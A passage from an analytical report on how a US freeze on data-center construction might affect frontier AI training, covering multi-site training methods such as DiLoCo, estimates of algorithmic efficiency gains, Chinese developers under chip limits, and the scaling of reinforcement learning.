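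Most of the load in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam was ordinary cloud computing and rented server space, and much of it had to stay near its users. Companies use Amsterdam's data centers partly because many networks meet there, and they want their servers close to one another. A training run can go anywhere with enough power, so a freeze on AI data centers would probably push a larger share of the blocked demand abroad than the freezes in these three places did.

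Cloud data halls also fill slowly, so much of Ireland's growth after 2021 could come from capacity that operators had reserved but not yet used. The United States may have less unused capacity, because developers of AI campuses are short of power and tend to switch on chips as soon as a hall is ready. A US freeze might therefore limit growth sooner after the last building opened than the Irish restrictions did.

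Developers did not train frontier models in any of the three places. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa, and Google trained PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, in Oklahoma. No leading developer had to change a training run because of a rule in Dublin or Singapore, so there is no example here of a developer responding to a freeze by moving chips from serving customers to training, lengthening a run or splitting it across sites. Electricity figures from the three places measure how fast buildings filled up, and a developer's training compute can grow much faster.

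## Experiments on training one model across several sites

Some US developers already split training runs between sites, though no rule requires it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data center and that Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Neither company has published the distances between the sites.

A construction freeze would make training across several sites more valuable. If all building stopped, no campus could expand, so a developer that wanted more power than its largest campus has would need to link existing campuses.

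### Why the chips keep in step

In each training step, groups of chips that hold identical copies of the model split up a batch of data. Each group runs its share through the model and calculates a gradient, which is a set of proposed changes to every parameter (the model's internal numbers) meant to improve the model's predictions. The groups then average their gradients and apply the result, so their copies are identical when the next step begins.

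Averaging gradients over long distances is hard because a gradient has one number for every parameter. At 16 bits per number, the gradient of a trillion-parameter model is 16 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take 27 minutes to send it once, while a training step takes seconds. Every group also has to wait for the slowest one, so one broken chip can stall the whole run.

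Chips within a group exchange data even more often, because they work together on one copy of the model. Developers can keep that traffic inside one campus and send only the gradient between sites. They can either build links fast enough to carry the gradient at every step, or let the sites train separately and merge their results less often.

### Dedicated fiber between campuses

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes the fast-link approach using a hypothetical training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect the sites. Together, the sites would have 10 GW of facility power, or about 7.5 GW of IT power, enough for 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs. In 100 days at 30 percent utilization, the GPUs would perform 5 × 10^28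 operations, 100 times Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

The calculation has four steps:

1. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and 2,000 trillion tokens of training data.
2. Past a certain batch size, adding data to a step hardly helps. Epoch AI puts that size at about 1.1 billion tokens for this run, which means 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each.
3. Signals need about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, and sending the gradient at 6 petabits (6 million gigabits) per second takes another 190.
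4. The exchange therefore takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5 percent of a step, even if the chips do nothing else in the meantime.

The links would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

The weakest assumption is the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolated from research on smaller runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used at most 63 million tokens per batch for its V3 model. If the useful batch were a tenth of what Epoch AI assumes, each step would last about half a second and the exchange would take almost half as long as the computing. Faster links would shorten the exchange, but the 24 milliseconds of travel time alone would be 5 percent of a step. Developers could avoid some of the delay by computing and communicating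 at the same time, a possibility Epoch AI left out to be cautious. A network of three or four campuses a few hundred kilometers apart would also have much shorter delays.

Real tests of this method have covered shorter distances or smaller models. In May 2025 Nvidia tried it with a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart. Google trained Gemini 2.5 in several nearby buildings, probably two to four by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI also reports that Google DeepMind has trained models across multiple campuses. Microsoft wants its planned network of AI data centers to "enable large-scale distributed training across multiple, geographically diverse Azure regions". Given these examples, a large developer could probably join neighboring campuses for a frontier run. The evidence for sites thousands of kilometers apart comes mostly from calculations.

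Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single large campus while they can get one. Long links between sites add equipment that can fail, complicate the software, and need permits in several states. A construction freeze would take away the single-campus option, so developers would have to train across linked sites.

### Where the 10 GW judgment comes from

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that US efforts to build power infrastructure and connect data centers in different regions are "likely enough to support training runs on the scale of 10 GW", and concludes that energy will probably not stop training compute from growing before the end of the decade. The only source it cites for this point is Epoch AI's article about the 23 gas plants, so the report and the article count as one piece of evidence, even though more than 100 experts contributed to the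 report.

That article gives less support to a 10 GW run under a freeze than the judgment suggests. Epoch AI says that these plants are unlikely to be ready to provide that much power, and uses them only to indicate how much might be available nearby. All 23 data centers would also be new buildings, so a ban on new starts would stop them all, and developers could connect only the halls they already had. The calculation still matters under a freeze because it suggests that distance and the cost of fiber would not prevent a very large run.

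Even with construction, 10 GW might not be enough, since Bengio and colleagues expect the largest training runs of 2030 to need 4 to 16 GW. Epoch AI's older analysis, *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, gave a range of 1 to 5 GW for a single campus by 2030 and 2 to 45 GW for a network of sites. The upper estimate for a network is so high because a network can draw on power in many regions, but this also requires building data centers there.

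### Merging less often

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication training. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on its own data for, for example, 100 steps without contacting the others. Each site then calculates how its model has changed. The sites average these changes, apply the average as one large update, and continue from the merged model. Merging every 100 steps cuts the traffic by a factor of 100 compared with merging after every step.

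The copies drift apart between merges, which makes the final model slightly worse. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the original experiments went up to 500 steps between merges with only a small loss in quality. The loss also grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the loss grows evenly with each doubling of sites, two sites waste about 13 percent of their compute and four waste about 24 percent, so four equal campuses would do the work of about three.

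A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into pieces and sends them one at a time while training continues. This and rounding the numbers to 4 bits cut the bandwidth to about a hundredth of what ordinary training needs. But the sites still have to keep pace with one another. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program collects pieces of the model from whichever groups of chips are ready, merges them and sends them back. A group that breaks down can rejoin later.

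In tests on models of up to 9 billion parameters, Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight groups of chips, produced about the same quality as ordinary training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for the ordinary version. Douillard (2026), in the Google DeepMind blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth between eight simulated data centers, while ordinary training needed 198.

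Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which data centers can often get without new cables. Douillard says this was more than 20 times faster than conventional methods. Those methods are slow over such links because the gradient would take 38 to 96 seconds to cross at every step.

In another of the paper's experiments, the eight groups used two generations of Google's TPU, and the slowest ran 18 percent behind the fastest even before the researchers added more variation. All the groups stayed busy, whereas a version that waited for the slowest group did useful work only 84 percent of the time. A developer that could not build new data centers would probably have different chip generations at different campuses, so being able to train across them would be useful. The test did not mix TPUs with chips from other companies.

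The other experiment simulated extra chips becoming available for part of each day, as they might when fewer customers are online. The number of groups rose from 4 to 16 for half of the computation, and training finished in 62 percent of the usual time, almost exactly the best possible result. A developer could use this method to train overnight on chips that serve customers during the day, though the test model had only 2 billion parameters.

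Splitting a run might also raise its utilization, because something is always broken in a very large cluster. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the eight-group method did useful work 88 percent of the time. Ordinary training did useful work 58 percent of the time if it could continue without broken chips, and 27 percent if it could not. The blog post compares 88 with 27, which makes the advantage look bigger. The researchers chose a harsh failure rate, and their real experiments used only about a thousand chips.

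### How the largest runs compare with the frontier

| Run | Method | Parameters | Sites | Link speed | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 10 GW design, on paper | Merging at every step | 72 trillion | 23 | 6 petabits per second | Up to 5 percent slower |
| Nvidia, 2025 | Merging at every step | 340 billion | 2, 1,000 km apart | Not reported | Not reported |
| INTELLECT-1, from the startup Prime Intellect | DiLoCo | 10 billion | Contributors' machines around the internet | Ordinary internet | 7 minutes of merging after every 38 of training |
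| Google, 2026 | Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | Not reported |
| Google, 2026 | Decoupled DiLoCo | 5 billion | 8 groups of chips | 0.84 gigabits per second, simulated | 0.3 points on text benchmarks |

The low-communication runs are much smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest ones over the internet used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's training compute or less. Google's 5-billion-parameter model took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, based on the common rule of six operations per parameter per token. In December 2025 a network called Templar was training a 72-billion-parameter model at a speed that would have taken about 18 years to match Grok 4's training compute.

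Projects that train models over the internet are growing about twentyfold a year, but Epoch AI doesn't expect them to catch up with the frontier this decade, mainly because they can't gather enough chips. A large developer has the chips, but it would be using the method on models a hundred times bigger than those in Google's experiments. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found that the method comes closer to matching the quality of ordinary training as models grow, but they measured this only between 2 and 9 billion parameters. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the original design's merging step as heavy on bandwidth and vulnerable to slow or failed machines, and tests a looser kind of merging on models of up to about a billion parameters.

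When one owner trains a model across a few campuses, dedicated fiber looks like the safer choice. Low-communication training would be a fallback for sites that are far apart or have poor links.

### A limit per site and a limit on the total

Suppose a developer has four campuses, each with 1 GW of IT power and filled with the same chips. Without links between them, its largest training run can use 1 GW. With fast links, it can use up to 4 GW, a fourfold gain equal to about ten months of growth at the old pace. With DiLoCo's losses, the gain is closer to threefold, or about eight months of growth.

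Linking campuses doesn't add to the developer's 4 GW of IT power. Every chip that joins the run stops serving customers or running experiments, so linking only increases the run's share of the developer's compute. Adding this gain to the two doublings estimated earlier for moving chips to training would count it twice, because most of those chips are at different sites and one run could use them only if the sites were linked.

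The benefit of training across several sites depends on how a developer's chips are spread out. OpenAI's Abilene campus has roughly a fifth of the facility power that forecasters expected the company to have by the end of 2026. Linking all its sites would make OpenAI's largest possible run about five times larger, or perhaps two to three times larger if half the chips kept doing other work. SpaceXAI has most of its computing power at Colossus 2, so adding the older Colossus 1 would increase its largest possible run by only about a fifth.

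Linking sites would also make small ones more useful. Three average US crypto mines, each too small for a frontier run, could together power more than 100,000 Blackwell GPUs.

A limit on the size of each site is therefore a weak limit on training compute. A developer could match the IT power of Colossus 2, the largest single site, with 23 to 29 linked sites just under New York's 50 MW threshold. The federal bill treats connected sites under common ownership as one data center, and judges might have to decide whether a fiber link counts as a connection. That question matters less under a national ban on all construction, because the small sites could not be built either.

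Upgrade bans could interfere with the links between sites. Epoch AI's design needs about 240 large network switches at each site, which officials enforcing design D might count as an upgrade. Low-communication training could avoid this problem by using existing connections.

Developers could also train one model across existing US campuses and new ones abroad. If the bandwidth savings in Google's simulation held for Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model, each link would need about 25 terabits per second, an eighth of MAREA's capacity. No one has tested the method on a model anywhere near that size. If it worked, a developer could add each new foreign hall to a run already using its American ones, and would not need to build a whole frontier campus overseas.

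## Studies that measure algorithmic efficiency

Linking sites, moving chips and refitting halls all increase training compute. Better algorithms let a developer get a stronger model from the same amount of compute, so AI could keep improving even if training compute stopped growing. None of the four freeze designs restricts research on algorithms.

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much training compute models need to reach it. If a model needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP to reach a certain test score last year and a new one needs 10^24, efficiency has tripled. A developer who uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP today then has 9 × 10^24 FLOP of effective compute by last year's standard. The measured gain usually includes improvements in training data as well as algorithms.

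In an early study of image recognition, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute required to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. They warned that this figure could greatly understate progress because it ignores abilities that 2012 methods could have produced only with an astronomical amount of compute.

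### Catch-up gains and frontier gains

A catch-up gain is a reduction in the compute needed to match an existing model's performance, such as when a startup reproduces last year's best model with a tenth of the compute. A frontier gain is an improvement in the best model that a leading developer can train with a given amount of compute. OpenAI would make a frontier gain if it used the same number of operations as last year's largest run and got a better model than any before it.

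Catching up to the frontier tends to be easier than advancing it. Followers can read about methods that worked and, once someone has trained a stronger model, they can train on its answers, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 essay by the researcher Anson Ho, gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the performance of BERT, an earlier language model, with about 3 percent of BERT's training compute.

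Under a construction freeze, catch-up gains in algorithmic efficiency would determine how quickly smaller developers reached the level of today's best models, while frontier gains would determine whether leading developers kept improving on those models. Frontier gains are therefore the better guide to whether a freeze would cap the most advanced AI.

### Estimates from models already released

The most widely cited estimate, a threefold gain each year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and put the total gain over that period at about 22,000-fold. The study covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls "clearly false". He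 accepts that this assumption could have made the estimate much too high or too low.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, took a different approach. They first put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. GPT-4 gets 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then assumed that capability depends on compute as follows:

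> capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The study estimates k by comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share the same training recipe. k averaged 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by about 0.30 units a year. A developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)) to get a year's worth of that improvement from compute alone.

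The sixfold estimate depends heavily on k. The second Llama generation gives a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1 to 50, where 1 means no algorithmic progress. They also estimated progress among the models with the best algorithms for their date, regardless of size, at about 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

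The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. The paper covers only catch-up gains, using models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author fitted a trend line through the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. The median line falls 16-fold a year, while an average that weights the levels by the author's judgment gives about 60-fold. For the following year, the author forecasts a 20-fold fall, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

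Unlike the 2024 study, MIRI's estimate includes post-training, the training that follows pretraining. This is an advantage because much recent progress came from post-training. But newer models may also score well because their developers tuned them to the benchmarks, and some use much more compute when they answer. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* calls the result an overestimate but says the yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given benchmark score looks reasonable.

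These estimates are not fully independent. Ho led the first two studies, and MIRI used Epoch AI's figures for training compute, so an error in those figures would affect several results at once. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is that algorithmic efficiency grows 10-fold a year for all training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. He points out that this rate is strange, because it would make DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that.

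### Taking the gains apart

Ablation studies also measure progress. Researchers train a model, remove or replace one part of the recipe, train again, and compare the compute each version needs.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main changes in language-model design since about 2012. The most important was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers, which nearly all leading language models now use. In their small models, all the tested changes together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the gains from each change tested separately. Even with generous allowances for untested changes, the total at small scale stayed under 100, far below 22,000.

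Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training larger models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to about 10^22 FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023, the transformer's advantage was several hundredfold. A better balance between model size and the amount of training data produced another gain that depended on scale. The total gain they could reconstruct is about 2.1 times a year, and these two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

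Gundlach and colleagues conclude that much of the apparently steady invention may be a few old ideas that yield larger gains as developers use more compute. This is a long extrapolation, because their experiments used at most about 10^18 FLOP and the paper stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

Data may matter more than architecture for algorithmic efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast), Patel and Han (2026) combined a typical model recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models with up to 10^19 FLOP. Newer data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The 2025 data and recipe together cut it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year. This is less than the factor of 44 from multiplying the two gains, even though Patel and Han found them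 mostly independent.

| Study | Method | Gain per year | Range or main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Statistical fit to models from 2012–2023 | 3 | Treats all developers as equally good |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | One capability scale from 38 benchmarks | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | Same scale | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| MIRI, catch-up only | Lines through the most efficient models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 | Forecast of 20 (2 to 200) |
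| Epoch AI | Ho's judgment after reviewing the estimates | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 compute | 2.1 | Long extrapolation |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6 | Leaves out post-training and synthetic data |

For the largest runs under a freeze, an algorithmic efficiency gain of 3 to 6 times a year seems most reasonable. The two ablation studies probably underestimate the gain because they leave out post-training, and MIRI's figure applies to catch-up rather than to the largest runs.

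### Three years without more compute

Suppose a developer's largest run stays for three years at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, effective compute grows 27-fold, to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP at first-year efficiency. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it grows 216-fold, to 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP.

On the old trend, training compute would also have grown fivefold a year:

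| | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| Effective compute after three years, training compute flat | 27 times | 216 times |
| Effective compute after three years on the old trend | 3,375 times | 27,000 times |
| Progress with flat compute, in years of the old trend | 1.2 | 1.6 |

In either case, the developer falls 125-fold behind the old trend, because training compute would have grown that much. It therefore makes 14 to 19 months of ordinary progress in three years of flat compute. The model still gets much better, so this is the second kind of cap, slower growth.

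The result is similar on the capability scale. Ho and colleagues estimate that with fixed compute, capability would still rise by 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 on the trend. Over three years it would rise by 0.9 units (about 20 months of progress on the trend) instead of 1.65. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year implies between 7 months and almost 3 years of such progress.

The calculation probably overestimates the progress of a developer whose compute is frozen, because it assumes that efficiency would grow as fast as it did when compute was growing. Patel and Han think better model recipes were valuable mainly because they let developers use more compute without training becoming unstable or running out of memory. A developer with flat compute would gain little from more work of that kind. Data cleaning would still help, but the internet has a limited amount of text to filter.

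### Does the search for better algorithms need more compute?

Developers spend most of their research compute on experiments, so a freeze that limited their chips could also slow the search for better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tests this idea on 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each one.

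About half of the 36 algorithmic innovations Barnett studied could have been developed under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2. Nine took almost no compute to develop because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

A construction freeze would restrict compute far less than any of those caps. The compute used to develop the more demanding innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett projects that by 2028 the median innovation will need about 1,000 H100s. That is less than 0.1 percent of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

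Barnett's method counts only the experiments in published papers. It leaves out failed attempts, most later tests of whether an idea works in a large model, and everything OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep secret. Those later tests may use the most compute. If an algorithm's advantage appears only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer, a small test can make it look mediocre. They say that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may "substantially slow AI algorithmic progress".

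A team at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar view in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They sorted innovations by whether their benefit depends on large amounts of compute. Those that work at any scale gave gains of up to 3.5 times, but the largest gains needed a lot of compute. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a guest article for Epoch AI, one team member adds that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances.

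In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast the length of tasks that AI can complete by assuming that it grows in proportion to the growth of compute. This assumption implies that AI would stop improving if compute stopped growing, which contradicts Ho and colleagues' estimate for fixed compute. The two could be partly reconciled if past gains depended on a growing supply of chips for experiments.

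Researchers might also respond to a compute shortage by looking for different kinds of algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that past algorithms may have favored large scale because compute was growing. Developers had little reason to look for methods that work best with a fixed amount of compute, and might find them if they had to. This has not been tested directly at a leading developer, because none has yet had to work for years with a fixed supply of chips.

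### Can researchers replace chips?

How a freeze affects algorithms also depends on whether a developer can make up for missing compute with more researchers, human or AI. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. When it is high, extra researchers can replace missing chips, but when it is near zero, more of either is of little use without more of the other.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from data on AI companies using two models. In the first, compute and labor are strong substitutes. In the second, which accounts for the rising cost of experiments at frontier scale, the elasticity is about zero. The result depends on whether progress requires experiments near the size of the largest runs, and Barnett disagrees with Gundlach and colleagues on the same point. Whitfill also co-wrote the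 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls these findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues treat research effort as a combination of human researchers, experimental compute and AI systems that do research. Its growth rate is the average of the growth rates of the three inputs, weighted by each one's share of spending. They assume that researchers, experimental compute and efficiency each triple every year.

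Their formula gives a rough idea of what a freeze could do. Assume that researchers account for a third of spending, a share they cite from a 2024 estimate, and that their number keeps tripling while compute for experiments and AI researchers stays flat. Research effort then grows by the cube root of 3, or about 1.4-fold a year, and efficiency gains would gradually slow to the same rate. If the slowdown came at once, three years of flat compute would raise effective compute only threefold, instead of 27-fold. That is about five months of ordinary progress. (The true shares are unknown, and a developer might get around some of the shortage by running better experiments.)

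AI could speed up research enough for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in researchers or compute. This is the closest that Cunningham and colleagues' model comes to a complete freeze. In their model, each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index would have to make research at least 15 percent more productive. The index uses the same method as Ho and colleagues' scale.

The researchers' best guess is that AI falls short of that threshold. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points gained since early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit, that is about 9 percent a point. The researchers think the engineers' figure is too high, so the true gain per point is probably lower, but they expect the effect to grow as models improve. Below the threshold, AI still speeds up research, but progress slows over time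 if nothing else grows.

AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Under a freeze, those systems would compete for chips with experiments, customers and the largest training run.

AI agents are also limited in what they can find on their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found cheap improvements early, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while returns to human work fell much more slowly. The experiment covered one narrow task and used a model from mid-2026 at the latest. The newest theoretical work doesn't settle the matter, since *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*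 (2026) leaves limits on experimental compute for future research.

### Chinese developers under chip limits

Chinese companies are the closest real example of capable developers working with restricted hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has barred the sale of the best AI chips to them. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. A tighter rule barred the H800 too in 2023.

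Based on the model size and data that DeepSeek published, its final training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. DeepSeek's model matched or beat Meta's on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, with less than a tenth of the compute.

This is good evidence that developers can do a lot with limited hardware, and some of DeepSeek's methods were direct responses to the slow links. It is weaker evidence about a freeze, because OpenAI and others already had models at about that level and DeepSeek was catching up. Barnett lists 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek developed only five, and he thinks even that share overstates its contribution because companies tend to cite their own work. Meta had also chosen a simpler design to make training more reliable.

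DeepSeek's figure also leaves out earlier research and experiments. Such work took most of the research compute at MiniMax and Z.ai, so scarce compute had not led them to give it up.

Barnett expects US export controls to have little effect on algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips for the research. The XLab team thinks the controls may slow AI progress but cannot stop it. Neither study measured what Chinese developers would have achieved with unrestricted chips. Chinese companies could also learn from American ones that had far more compute. By contrast, a US freeze would hold back the leading developers, who have no stronger models to copy.

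## Scaling experiments on reinforcement learning and inference-time compute

Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, without a larger pretraining run or a single huge campus. They can train it with more reinforcement learning (RL), or use more inference-time compute on each answer by having the model reason for longer or make several attempts in parallel and picking one.

### One cycle of reinforcement learning

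Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE*, describe how developers train a model to work through tasks over many turns. One cycle goes like this:

1. The developer gives the current model a batch of tasks, such as operating a simulated household or fixing a bug in a program.
2. The model makes several attempts at each task. It writes an action, reads the result and continues until the attempt succeeds or fails.
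3. A program or a second model scores every attempt.
4. A group of training chips adjusts the model's parameters so that it becomes more likely to repeat what worked.
5. The developer copies the new parameters to the chips that generate attempts, and the cycle starts again.

Generating the attempts usually takes the most time, roughly half to three quarters of each cycle. Gholipour (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, timed 60 cycles on a 32-billion-parameter model. Attempts took 49 percent of the time, or 58 percent when the model reasoned at greater length. Other measurements are higher, at 65 percent on average across four training methods in *SRT* (2026), over 70 percent in Gao and colleagues' tests, and 60 to 80 percent in *BatchGen* (2026). Those three papers all propose ways to speed up this stage, so the researchers had a reason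 to test settings where it dominates.

Much of that time is waiting. In Gao and colleagues' tests, three quarters of the attempts finished within the first 30 percent of the stage, and many chips then sat idle until the slowest attempts ended. Developers can avoid the wait by letting the generating chips keep using a slightly outdated copy of the model while the training chips work. *CTRL* (2026) describes a limit on how far behind that copy may fall. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best results when the training chips could run up to eight updates ahead of the copy.

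### Attempts on scattered and older chips

This tolerance for delay makes RL much easier to spread across sites than pretraining. The chips that generate attempts don't need to exchange data with one another. Each group needs a copy of the model, some tasks and updated parameters every few minutes.

Gao and colleagues tried this on chips that were already serving users. They trained models of 8 and 32 billion parameters on up to 48 H800s, and borrowed up to 64 more from a separate cluster that was answering a recorded day of user requests. A 200-gigabit link connected the two clusters. Training ran 1.3 to 3.3 times faster than on the training chips alone, partly because it used more chips. Users' requests still met their speed targets, and the models reached nearly the same scores.

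The link could be slow because RL changes a model very little at each step. More than 95 percent of the parameters stayed the same from one update to the next, so the system sent only the changes, which took about 20 seconds even at 20 gigabits per second. If that held for a trillion-parameter model, the changes and their positions would total about 2.4 trillion bits and take four minutes to send at 10 gigabits per second. That would be tolerable, since *SortedRL* (2026) reports that a cycle on a 32-billion-parameter model can spend 15 to 20 minutes generating attempts. Nobody has published a test at the trillion-parameter scale.

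Older chips are also less of a handicap here, because writing text depends mostly on memory speed, which has improved less in new chips than arithmetic has. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the weights of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, at about 500 gigabytes in 4-bit form. A server with eight older H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model but with little room left for the text of long conversations. Older chips are at more of a disadvantage on tasks with many turns, because the model has to read a long history at each turn, and reading is mostly arithmetic.

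Under a construction freeze, a developer could therefore reserve its newest campus for pretraining and step 4, and generate attempts in older cloud data centers, converted crypto mines or rented space abroad. A limit on the size of each site would barely slow RL.

### How capability grows with more RL

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart that is still the usual starting point for this subject. One panel plots scores on AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, against RL compute, and the other plots them against inference-time compute. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but each seems to span about a hundredfold increase.

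Philosopher Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares how scores rise with inference-time compute and with RL training. A 100-fold increase in inference-time compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while the same increase in RL training raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, RL training would need to increase 10,000-fold to match a 100-fold increase in inference-time compute. Results for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, fit this pattern, with scores on a version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase in RL training.

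Khatri and colleagues ran a controlled study, with open methods and more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. They trained mostly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers, changed one part of the recipe at a time, and then ran their best recipe for 100,000 GPU-hours. Scores followed a curve that flattens:

> share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

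C is the RL compute spent so far, C_mid is the amount that yields half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 for the best recipe in one set of tests. At that value, a developer at C_mid who triples the compute goes from 50 to 90 percent of the possible gain, and one who spends ten times as much gets 99 percent. After that, more RL on the same model and tasks would add almost nothing. Data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run were enough to predict the rest of the curve correctly.

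However, longer reasoning during training and a larger model each raised this ceiling. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has about twice as many active parameters as the 8-billion-parameter model, overtook it with a sixth of the RL compute. Still, 100,000 GPU-hours is a small run by frontier standards. If the chips at Colossus 2 are all Blackwells, together they would use that much compute in about 12 minutes.

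In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how a developer should split a fixed budget between pretraining and RL. They used chess because a computer can check every move and small models can play reasonably well. Models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters were pretrained on records of human games, then trained with RL on puzzles. The best share for RL grew with the total budget, from 5 to 32 percent for a 20-million-parameter model. But RL achieved little on a model with too little pretraining, and models pretrained on more games improved more with each tenfold increase in RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics behaved similarly.

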